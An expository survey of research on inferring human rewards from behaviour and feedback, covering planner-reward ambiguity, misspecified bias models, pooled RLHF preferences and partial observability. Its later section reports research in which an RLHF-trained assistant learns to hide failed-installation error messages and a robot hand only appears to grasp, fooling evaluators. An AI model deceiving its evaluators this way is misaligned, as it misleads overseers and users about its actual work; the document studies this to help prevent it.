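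Suppose the resident picks dish A over dish B 73% of the time. In the Boltzmann formula, this means that β(r(A) − r(B)) is 1. She may be noisily rational, with β = 1, and value A one unit more than B. She may be noisily anti-rational, with β = −1, and value B one unit more than A, like the polite resident who asks more often for the dish she likes less. Or she may pick A 73% of the time out of habit, in which case her rewards could be anything. Someone who wanted to please her would bring A in the first case and B in the second, and would not know which to bring in the third. Armstrong and Mindermann state the theorem for deterministic policies, but the proof also works for choice probabilities like these.

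When the learner knows that β is positive but not how large it is, only the scale of the reward remains unknown. If β may also be negative, the sign of the reward is unknown too.

Observing the resident in other environments may not help. Amin and Singh could learn about an agent by moving the walls of its maze because they assumed that it took the best route in every maze. If the planner is unknown, it may return the agent's actual route in every maze regardless of the reward. Asking the resident doesn't help either if her answers are more behaviour, since an anti-rational resident might name the dish she likes less.

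Her actions also depend on what she believes. If she walks to the lounge at four, she may want company, or she may want tea and wrongly believe that staff serve it there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as a further unknown and examines what the agent might do, given that uncertainty, when circumstances change.

Armstrong and Mindermann see in their theorem an instance of Hume's claim that no description of what is can establish what ought to be without a further assumption. They also put the point in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function R explains a policy π, a learner has to average over planners p:

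P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The last factor is how plausible the learner finds each planner before seeing any behaviour. Without it, the sum has no value.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing a policy to be tolerable whatever the resident wants can do little to limit the helper's worst-case *regret*, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the one the helper follows. For any policy the helper chooses, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Their proof adapts a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for learners that observe a corrupted version of the reward.

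Let M be the largest possible regret, and let R be a reward function under which some bad policy incurs it, so that the best policy for R beats the bad one by M. Under R, the helper's policy is worth at least M/2 less than the best policy or at least M/2 more than the bad one. In the first case, the helper's regret under R is at least M/2. In the second case, reversing the sign of every reward makes the bad policy beat the helper's by at least M/2, so the helper's regret under −R is at least M/2. The resident's behaviour rules out neither R nor −R, so the helper cannot guarantee regret below M/2.

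If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the kitchen's regret for one dinner is at most 2, which happens when it serves a dish worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin between the dishes gives a worst-case expected regret of 1, half the maximum, but uses no information about the resident.

The bound concerns the worst case and does not show that −R is at all likely. Most people would find it far-fetched that a resident keeps choosing the dish she hates. To use that judgment, a learner needs to rank hypotheses by plausibility, and the usual general-purpose ranking is by simplicity.

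### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then construct three compatible pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person but that take little more code than the policy itself:

- The resident wants nothing, with a reward of zero everywhere, and her planner returns her policy regardless.
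- Her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These *degenerate* pairs are short because each can be built from the shortest compatible pair. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three, so each is longer than the shortest pair by at most those few lines. The pair that people would accept as the right one can be altered in a similar way, by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back before planning. The new pair produces the same behaviour and is about as long, but according to it the resident wants the opposite of everything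 she wants according to the original.

The strength of these results depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if the operations just described add at most c to the length of a program. For such a language, they prove that the degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum length and that the sign-flipped pair is within c of the original. The view that any language people would use has a small c is a judgement, and they label the claims that depend on it semi-formal. A contrived language could encode the right pair as a single symbol and make every other pair very long, and theorists have no agreed definition that excludes such languages. The claim that the pair people would endorse is much longer than the shortest one is a conjecture.

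They support the conjecture with several observations. In one experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that separates the resident's wants from her biases must specify the size of every such effect. It must also specify one answer where people disagree. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Slovic and Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, the answers differed, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument. Finally, nobody has found a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour, although people have studied human rationality for thousands of years.

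These observations show that the right pair is complex, but the conjecture needs more than that. The policy is complex too, and the right pair might still be the shortest way to generate it. If so, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, and a small difference in length can matter a great deal. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. The case against using simplicity to exclude degenerate pairs therefore depends on the unproved conjecture. The sign-flipped pair is a problem even without the conjecture, because a programmer can write a reward function as a list of harms to minimise about as easily as a list of goods to maximise. There is therefore no reason to expect the right pair to be reliably shorter than the sign-flipped one.

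Physics has a similar ambiguity, but it matters less there. A physicist who explains the world by laws and initial conditions could equally propose a law under which nothing ever changes and an initial condition that lists every event in history. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics, so one might object that the argument proves too much. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the Occam paper, considers two theories of gravity that make exactly the same predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice, because either theory will do for making predictions. Two explanations of the resident may also predict her behaviour equally well, but still imply that the kitchen should serve her different dishes.

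Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising running time as well as length does not rule out the planner that ignores its reward function, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the interpretation in which the resident wants nothing, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the one in which she wants to do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This rules out all three degenerate pairs, but one can build another by using the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

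### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation alone cannot justify. They regard this as a reason to look for good assumptions, and hope that a minimal set would let the learner infer the rest from data.

An obvious candidate is the assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. This settles the 73% example, because if the resident does better than chance by her own standards, β is positive and she prefers A. It also excludes the sign-flipped pair, whose planner is as bad at pursuing its reward as the original planner is good at pursuing its own. But it does not exclude the second degenerate pair, because a resident who wants only to do what she does succeeds perfectly. If she leaves her reading glasses in her room and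 orders the wrong dish, that pair implies she wanted the wrong dish. The more weight a learner puts on effective planning, the more of her mistakes it will interpret as wants, and a helper who believes the result will find nothing to improve.

Also requiring a short reward function excludes this pair, since a list of everything she does is as long as her policy, but it doesn't resolve subtler cases. Suppose she often talks of getting fit but usually skips her exercises. A short reward function with an effective planner would imply that she values rest more than fitness. That may be right, or she may value fitness more and lack willpower. The two requirements together favour the first explanation whether or not it is true.

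Another response is to stop relying on behaviour alone and examine how the person reached the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house. Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he will probably win. These exactly opposite rewards lead to the same action. If we could observe her decision procedure, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because the chance of winning was high or because it was low.

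This works only if the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. For a human brain, someone has to establish which activity represents what, and then decide which of those things count as wants. Neuroscience could provide evidence about what the activity represents, but deciding what counts as a want again requires a normative assumption, though perhaps a much less contentious one than we would need if we had only behaviour to go on.

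People often judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. A machine could in principle get these assumptions by asking people which of their actions were mistakes. It would still have to assume that the answers are informative, and choose between them when they conflict. People's judgements of their own values can also change with the order of the questions. Even so, agreement on ordinary cases may be enough for many purposes. Few people would dispute, for example, that a resident who orders the wrong dish without her glasses has made a mistake.

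### Learning the bias from data

Machine learning often replaces hand-written assumptions with models fitted to data, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why this falls short for human bias. In his *easy goal inference problem*, we have unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. We must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He considers even this version wide open.

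He argues that a learner normally improves by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate her. To do better than she does, a machine needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and more accurate predictions don't identify them. In narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, people are close enough to rational for a simple model of error to work, but he doubts that this approach could work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that a theory of the mind might show that the question of what the brain optimises is ill-defined. The most principled answer is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is looking for.

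*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tests how well algorithms can infer a person's rewards under weak assumptions about how she plans. Both of its algorithms assume that she plans in the same way across similar tasks, and each adds one further assumption. The first algorithm is given her true rewards in some tasks, learns her planner from those tasks and then infers her rewards in the others. The second is given no rewards but assumes that she is close to optimal. It trains a model planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

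The researchers simulated twelve demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One was optimal, and the others had biases, such as seeing only nearby rewards or underestimating the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve also chose noisily. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, and the first algorithm was also given the rewards behind 7,000 of them. The planner was a neural network whose layers approximate the calculation of an optimal plan. To score an algorithm, the researchers planned optimally for the reward it had inferred and measured the percentage of the maximum true reward that this plan earned.

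| Method | Average over the 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator only |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Assume the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Learn the planner, no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assume optimal, with an exact planner | 71.9% | 98.1% |

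On average, learning the demonstrator's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless consider this benefit small compared with what they lost by using an approximate neural planner, since an exact planner reached 98.1%. But the exact planner got that score when the demonstrator was optimal, as the planner assumed. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner did worse than either learning method, because it scored below 9% for two of the noisy ones.

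The most instructive row is for the learner with no starting point, which does not assume that the demonstrator is competent. The reward it infers is almost useless. It scores 2.6% for every demonstrator, as we would expect if the inferred reward did not depend on the demonstrations. But when the researchers moved the walls and asked each method to predict an optimal demonstrator's actions, this learner was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. The better predictor was far worse at inferring what the demonstrator wanted, as Christiano's argument would suggest.

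*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the model of behaviour from data. Methods that rely on known rewards are harder to use with real people than in simulations, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) ask in *Human irrationality* how an experimenter could establish a subject's true reward. If the experimenter relies on the subject's reports or behaviour and misjudges the biases that affect them, the mistake will carry over into the training data and any planner learned from it. Experimenters can partly avoid this by setting the goal themselves, as in a game with a score, but they must then assume that people have the same biases in the game as in the rest of their lives. Shah and colleagues doubt that this holds when the tasks differ much.

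### Confidence in the wrong reward

Most methods fix a human model in advance. Suppose staff always name soup first, and being named first adds two units to the log-odds that a resident asks for a dish. This resident prefers fish by one unit. With β = 1, her log-odds of asking for soup are −1 + 2 = 1, so she asks for soup 73% of the time. The kitchen doesn't know about the order effect and considers only two possibilities, that she prefers soup by one unit or fish by one unit. After ten answers, it will typically give odds of about 100 to 1 that she prefers soup. After a hundred, the odds will typically be around 10^20 to 1.

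More answers cannot correct this error, because as data accumulate, a learner settles on whichever candidate reward best predicts the answers under its own human model, and that may not be the true reward. Even if the kitchen considered preferences of every size, it would converge on a preference for soup of exactly one unit. The kitchen can correct the error by varying the order in which staff name the dishes, but it will think to do so only if it already suspects that the order affects her answers. When staff name fish first, she asks for soup only about 5% of the time, a change that her taste in food cannot explain.

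Shah and colleagues, citing Steinhardt and Evans (2017), warn that a mistaken model of bias can lead to arbitrarily bad results. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated how long the work would take. A learner that instead assumes she overvalues immediate rewards may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

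*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this *behavioural* misspecification from the *statistical* kind, in which the learner's functions are not flexible enough to represent the right answer. A larger neural network may fix the statistical kind. When the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the data still determine a reward under that model, but it may not be the person's own.

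Getting only β wrong does less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a person follows the Boltzmann rule over time, a learner with the wrong β infers her true reward multiplied by a constant, provided that this rescaled reward is among its candidates. The rescaling leaves the best plan unchanged.

### How large an error matters

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* reports a theorem by Skalse and Abate (2022) that an incorrect human model almost always yields an incorrect reward function. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds the right optimal policies in the limit only if the person takes the best actions most often. The resident who hears soup first does not meet this condition. If the pull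 of the first dish were half a unit instead of two, she would ask for soup 38% of the time. The kitchen would then correctly serve fish, though it would still underestimate how much she prefers it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how wrong the inferred reward can be. They describe the reward by a list of parameters and measure the error in the human model by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Their first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any assumed human model and any finite set of observed actions, some true human model arbitrarily close to the assumed one makes the squared error of the learner's estimate exceed half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. This holds even though the theorem requires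 every observed action to be the person's single most likely action under her true reward.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether she prefers high or low numbers. The learner sees her pick a number once, say 0.9, and concludes that θ is high. Now suppose that people with θ below 0.001 follow the assumed model except in a tiny window around 0.9, where each number is a billion times more likely than under the model. If the window is narrow enough, the overall distribution of their choices barely changes. But the observed number is now far more likely to come from someone with a very low θ, so the learner's conclusion is almost as wrong as it could be.

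Hong and colleagues point out that the construction places the bias exactly at the actions in the data. Those actions are also unrepresentative, because the window can be so narrow that the person would almost never pick a number inside it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every dataset, but we can conclude little from it about the data a learner is likely to see.

For typical data, they prove a more encouraging result under a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as one reward parameter increases, an action that has become less likely cannot become more likely again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead her to choose vanilla. Where the condition holds with a constant c, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the true and assumed policies, so improving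 the human model lowers the bound on the error.

The proof of the guarantee assumes that the data would identify the reward if the learner had the right human model. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation task that violates the condition. The ceiling can also be very high. When a person misjudges how her actions affect the world, Hong and colleagues' bound on the divergence is 2kR/(1 − γ)² times her largest error about the transition probabilities, where k is the number of actions and R the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000. The theorem bounds the error in the reward's parameters, but in some environments a small error in those parameters greatly affects the resulting plan.

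Their experiments gave better results than the bounds guarantee. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated either how often they would slip or how much later rewards mattered. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some misjudged the power of the engines and others were still learning to play. The error in the inferred reward stayed small in each case when the human model was only slightly wrong. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game, many of whom crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell. But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, and a person's wants have many more dimensions in which an error in the human model could show up.

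### When bias makes wants easier to infer

A bias can help or hurt inference, depending on whether the learner knows about it. Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The simulated people acted in twenty small random environments, and the learner used exact Bayesian inference to choose among 64 possible reward functions. When the learner knew the bias and saw thirty steps of behaviour, seven of the eight kinds revealed more about the reward, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias based on loss aversion.

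A rational person may do the same thing under many different reward functions. In one test by Chan and colleagues, a driver merges into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves in much the same way however much she values speed. One who plans only three steps ahead overtakes by going off the road if she cares enough about speed, and otherwise merges normally. Observing the far-sighted driver removed only 0.004 of the learner's roughly 1.39 nats of uncertainty about which of four rewards she had. Observing the short-sighted driver removed 0.696 nats, about half. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals it completely.

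A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality lost this advantage, and its conclusions were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one farther off. The learner assumes that she has seen both and infers that the far one is not much better.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the gentle decline that Hong and colleagues found, because the two studies compare different things. Hong and colleagues increased the error in the human model gradually from zero, while Chan and colleagues compared a correct model with one that left out the bias entirely. Chan and colleagues also scored the learner by the probability it gave to the true reward, and confident mistakes score very badly on that measure.

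Their simulations also suggest that a learner need not know a person's bias exactly. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of a learner that knew a person was short-sighted but modeled the short-sightedness incorrectly, for example by treating a fixed planning horizon as a steep discount on the future. But each simulated person had only one bias, taken from a list the researchers had written. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered.

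## How the form of feedback changes what can be learned

When two explanations of a person's behaviour fit equally well in one environment, observing her in a new environment can tell them apart. Asking her a different kind of question can also do this, even if her circumstances stay the same. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on what the true reward function could be, so adding a second kind of feedback can rule out candidates but never add any.

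### Tastes that go together

Suppose the kitchen wants to put two dishes on Friday's menu and let each resident pick the one she likes better. It now needs to know whether the people who like soup also like stew, because if the same people like both dishes, everyone else will have nothing they like. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. It models the rewards that a randomly chosen person assigns to n options as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution, and assumes that she picks the option with the highest reward. The distribution's means show how popular each option is, and its covariances show which tastes go together.

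Suppose residents' rewards from soup, stew and curry each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Whichever two dishes the kitchen offers, half the residents choose each, because the difference between the two rewards is symmetric around zero. This is true whether tastes for soup and stew are unrelated or have a correlation of 0.9. But the value of a menu offering both depends heavily on that correlation. The better of the two is worth 0.56 to the average resident if the tastes are unrelated, and only 0.18 if their correlation is 0.9.

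Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons always leave this gap. For any means and covariances and any n of at least three, infinitely many other combinations give the same pairwise frequencies. This is because the model has n(n − 1)/2 + n − 2 unknowns, even after we fix the zero point and the unit, but there are only n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With three dishes, there are four unknowns and three frequencies.

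Offering all three dishes at once supplies the missing information. If the tastes are unrelated, each dish wins a third of the time. If tastes for soup and stew have a correlation of 0.9, curry wins 45% of the time, because soup and stew compete for the same residents. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to three options predicts a third for each dish in both cases. Debreu noticed the problem in 1960. If commuters split evenly between red and blue buses, and a second company starts running red buses, such a model predicts that two thirds of commuters will prefer red.

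A best-of-three answer is informative because it reports two preferences of the same person at the same moment. A resident who picks curry prefers it to both soup and stew. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues first recover how often each ranking occurs. For instance, the frequency of "soup, then stew, then curry" is how often stew beats curry minus how often stew beats both soup and curry. Since only differences between rewards affect choices, the residents' tastes for three dishes form a cloud of points in a plane. Three lines through the origin cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The share of points on one side of a line gives the distance from the cloud's centre to that line, relative to the cloud's spread. Once we rescale the cloud to make it round, the share of points in the slices between two lines gives the angle between them. We can reconstruct the cloud from these distances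 and angles.

With more than three dishes, the reconstructed triples can be put on one scale because the spread of the difference between soup and stew must be the same in every triple that contains both. Reconstructing every triple of n dishes would take on the order of n³ reconstructions, but the paper's estimator needs only about n², ignoring logarithmic factors. It runs in polynomial time, and a matching lower bound shows that even a learner with unlimited computation would need nearly as much data. On several real datasets, the method also improved predictions of individual people's preferences.

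The guarantee depends on the normal distribution. Best-of-three answers, like pairwise ones, also leave the zero point of each person's rewards unknown.

### Pooled answers from people who disagree

RLHF developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit a single reward function to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences the answers but that the learner doesn't see, such as who gave them. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats another one, as in the voting rule of the same name.

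The Borda count can reverse the order of the average rewards. Suppose 80% of the residents mildly prefer fish, 20% long for curry, and everyone answers with β = 1:

| | Soup | Fish | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 80% of residents | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward for 20% of residents | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average reward | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 45% | 69% | 36% |

Curry has the highest average reward but the lowest Borda count. A resident who values curry 5 units above fish already picks it 99.3% of the time, so raising the gap to 10 units would hardly change her answers. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs.

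Developers might still prefer the Borda count to the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also state that the two orders agree if, roughly, people's deviations from the average reward follow the same distribution for every option and are independent between options. The table violates this condition because residents differ far more about curry than about soup.

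A cleverer method could not recover the averages from the same data. In a hypothetical home, two thirds of the residents prefer fish to soup by 1 unit, and the other third prefer soup by about 3.23 units. Fish gets 73% of the answers from the first group and 4% from the second, which comes to exactly half overall, even though soup is worth 0.41 units more on average. In a second home with the two dishes swapped, fish is worth 0.41 units more. Each anonymous answer is equally likely to favor fish or soup in both homes, so the kitchen cannot work out which home it is in, however many answers it collects.

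Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this for people who never make mistakes, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends it to any continuous model of noisy choice. This obstacle is separate from the unknown β of earlier sections, because here β is known and is the same for everyone in both homes.

The Borda count also depends on which comparisons the developers collected. In one example by Shirali and colleagues, two kinds of user are equally common and there are three possible responses. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. The researchers also estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared could reorder the options, and in 136 it could change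 which one ranked first.

Developers can at least detect that hidden context is present. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of rewards to each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in fitted rewards for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined.

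### Several answers from the same person

The kitchen could record who gave each answer and ask every resident about soup and fish twice. If everyone were indifferent between the dishes, half the residents would answer the same way both times. In either of the two divided homes, 71% would. The kitchen could therefore detect disagreement that it would miss if the answers were anonymous. Shirali and colleagues show that a learner can use such pairs of answers to estimate how much the difference in reward varies from person to person, and then correct the usual fit for that variation.

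The correction is only approximate, and two answers may not be enough, as the two homes show. In both, 35.7% of residents say soup twice and 35.7% say fish twice. A third answer distinguishes the homes. Where soup is better on average, 31% of residents say soup three times and 26% say fish three times, and in the other home these figures are reversed. This assumes that a resident's answers are independent given her wants. If she remembers what she said last week and repeats it to be consistent, the later answers add no information.

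If the learner knows which groups exist and can ask a member of each one every question, it can recover the average preference exactly. Shirali and colleagues do this by keeping only the questions on which all the groups agree. For people who follow the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of a unanimous "soup" against a unanimous "fish" are the product of the individual odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the individual preferences. In the first home, the kitchen would ask two residents who each prefer fish by 1 unit and one who prefers soup by 3.23. The log-odds of unanimity are then 3.23 − 1 − 1 = 1.23, and dividing by three gives the average preference of 0.41.

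But such a trio agrees only about 9% of the time, and the method discards the other answers. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three groups, any objective that trains a language model directly, without a separate reward model, must ignore every question that divides the groups if it is to converge on the right behaviour. Fitting a separate reward function to each group and averaging them uses all the answers, but requires training and storing several models. In a test with simulated annotators who liked long, short or medium-length replies, a reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for one trained on pooled labels.

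### How much a pooled learner can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*. This is the average reward of the best available policy divided by the average reward of the policy a method produces, in the worst case over populations. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and β measures how decisively people choose. On this scale, the residents in the table have β = 10.

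If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options, however many people answer. The bound is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. The population in the proof resembles the divided homes. A small minority gives one dish a reward of 1 and the others 0, while the majority gives that dish 0 and every other dish a tiny reward. With the right group sizes, every comparison is a coin toss, so a learner can only guess which dish is the special one.

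Zhao and colleagues found a loss of order √m, for m skills, when a labeller who never errs makes the comparisons. In classical voting results, losses also grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. Gölz and colleagues found that when people make random errors, the loss depends on β instead of growing with the number of options, because the errors carry some information about how much people care.

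Methods differ in how close they come to the bound. Without any constraint on the final policy, RLHF chooses the option with the highest Borda count. When β is large, its distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum, and it grows no faster than β². An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, matches the bound exactly. It looks for a mixture of responses that wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against any other mixture the developers allow.

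The difference becomes much larger when developers keep a model close to its original behaviour, as they normally do in RLHF. Suppose most comparisons involve a response that this constraint lets the model give only rarely. A single score cannot fit all the pooled answers, so fitting sacrifices accuracy on the few comparisons between responses the model can give often. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF's distortion then grows exponentially with β, but Nash learning keeps its original guarantee under the constraint.

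When each person gives two or more answers, the lower bound applies only to methods that rarely choose an option that loses to every other option by a majority. These methods include RLHF and Nash learning. Other methods might use the links between one person's answers, as the three-answer test does.

### Decisions under uncertainty

When the kitchen staff knew only that a resident liked soup best, then fish, then curry, they could not tell whether she would rather have fish every Friday or alternate soup and curry. Her choice between fish for certain and a coin toss between the other two would show which she preferred. Many ordinary decisions also involve uncertain outcomes, and Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out what an observer can learn from them.

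Suppose a nurse at the home must decide whether to call an ambulance for a resident with chest pain. She assigns a loss of c to a false alarm and 1 − c to a missed heart attack. If the probability of a heart attack is q, her expected loss is c(1 − q) if she calls and (1 − c)q if she waits, so she should call whenever q is at least c. A nurse who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a false alarm has c = 0.1 and calls once the probability reaches 10%. An observer can infer how she weighs the two errors from the probability at which she switches from waiting to calling.

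If a perfect test told the nurse whether the resident was having a heart attack, she would call exactly when he was, and so would any other nurse who prefers right decisions to wrong ones, whatever her threshold c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that decisions made without uncertainty reveal nothing about c beyond that preference. Under uncertainty, on the order of 1/(p·ε) decisions are enough for an observer to learn c to within ε, where p is the density of cases near the nurse's threshold. If the probabilities she encounters are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p is 1, and learning c to within 0.01 takes on the order of a hundred decisions. If cases near her threshold are a tenth as common, it takes ten times as many.

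The calculation assumes that the nurse and the observer both know the true probabilities. A nurse with c = 0.2 who believes every risk is twice as high as it really is will also call at 10%, and the observer will mistake her overestimate for a greater fear of missing a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell allow for some mistakes. If a decision maker ignores part of the evidence but otherwise decides as well as she can, her choices still reveal c, provided the observer knows which part she ignores. Under a further smoothness condition, the observer needs only a list of the parts she might be ignoring.

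### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Uncertainty in the nurse's situation helps an observer who knows what she knew, but it misleads one who assumes that she knew everything, as standard RLHF assumes of its evaluators. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched system is worth 0. An error message tells her that the installation failed. If she sees an empty log, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant did nothing or that it failed and hid the error, so she values the empty log at −2.5. She prefers the empty log to the error message 92% of the time, so RLHF assigns a hidden failure a reward 2.5 units higher than a visible one, and an assistant trained on this reward will hide its errors.

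In general, let G list the true value of each possible course of events, and let the matrix B hold the probabilities that the evaluator assigns to each course given what she has seen. Her comparisons reveal the averages B·G, up to a constant, and RLHF uses these averages as if they were G. Lang and colleagues prove that, when events fully determine what she sees, any suboptimal policy that results inflates its apparent performance by deception, sacrifices true value to make a good impression (for instance, by filling the log with needless detail), or both. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic.

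A learner that knows B can try to infer G from the averages. Sometimes this recovers G completely, and then a slightly wrong B does only limited harm. In other cases, different values of G produce the same averages. If the assistant's user reports only on whole logs, her answers fix the average value of "untouched" and "failed in secret" at −2.5, but the two values could be 0 and −5 or −5 and 0. A learner that settled on the second pair would keep hiding errors. Lang and colleagues find cases where a policy optimal for one of the remaining candidates for G has arbitrarily high regret.

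Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, narrow the candidates by describing events through features that the evaluator cares about. Suppose she cares only whether the installation failed, and failure has value f. An error message is then worth f to her and an empty log f/2. She prefers the empty log by 2.5 units, so f = −5 for hidden and open failures alike. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the evaluator's beliefs about the features, across everything she might see, are enough to determine the value of every course of events.

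Their approach could help with a mistake from early experiments on learning from human feedback, in which evaluators rewarded a simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. A learner that knew the evaluators believed the object was in the hand could assign reward to real grasps and not apparent ones. But someone has to give the learner the evaluators' features and beliefs. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a broader model that *covers* the evaluator's true one, meaning that it can express her values and beliefs even if the learner doesn't know exactly which features she uses. However, a broader model has more unknowns for her feedback to determine.

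### A test for feedback channels

Saravanan (2026), in *The Feedback-Operator Theorem*, asks whether feedback is enough to determine which of two policies is better. Each policy has a list of consequences, and a feedback channel reports on the difference between the two lists, though it may omit parts of it. The channel determines how the two policies rank if and only if any two achievable differences that produce the same report also imply the same ranking. This is the condition that Skalse and colleagues apply to reward functions, applied here to consequences.

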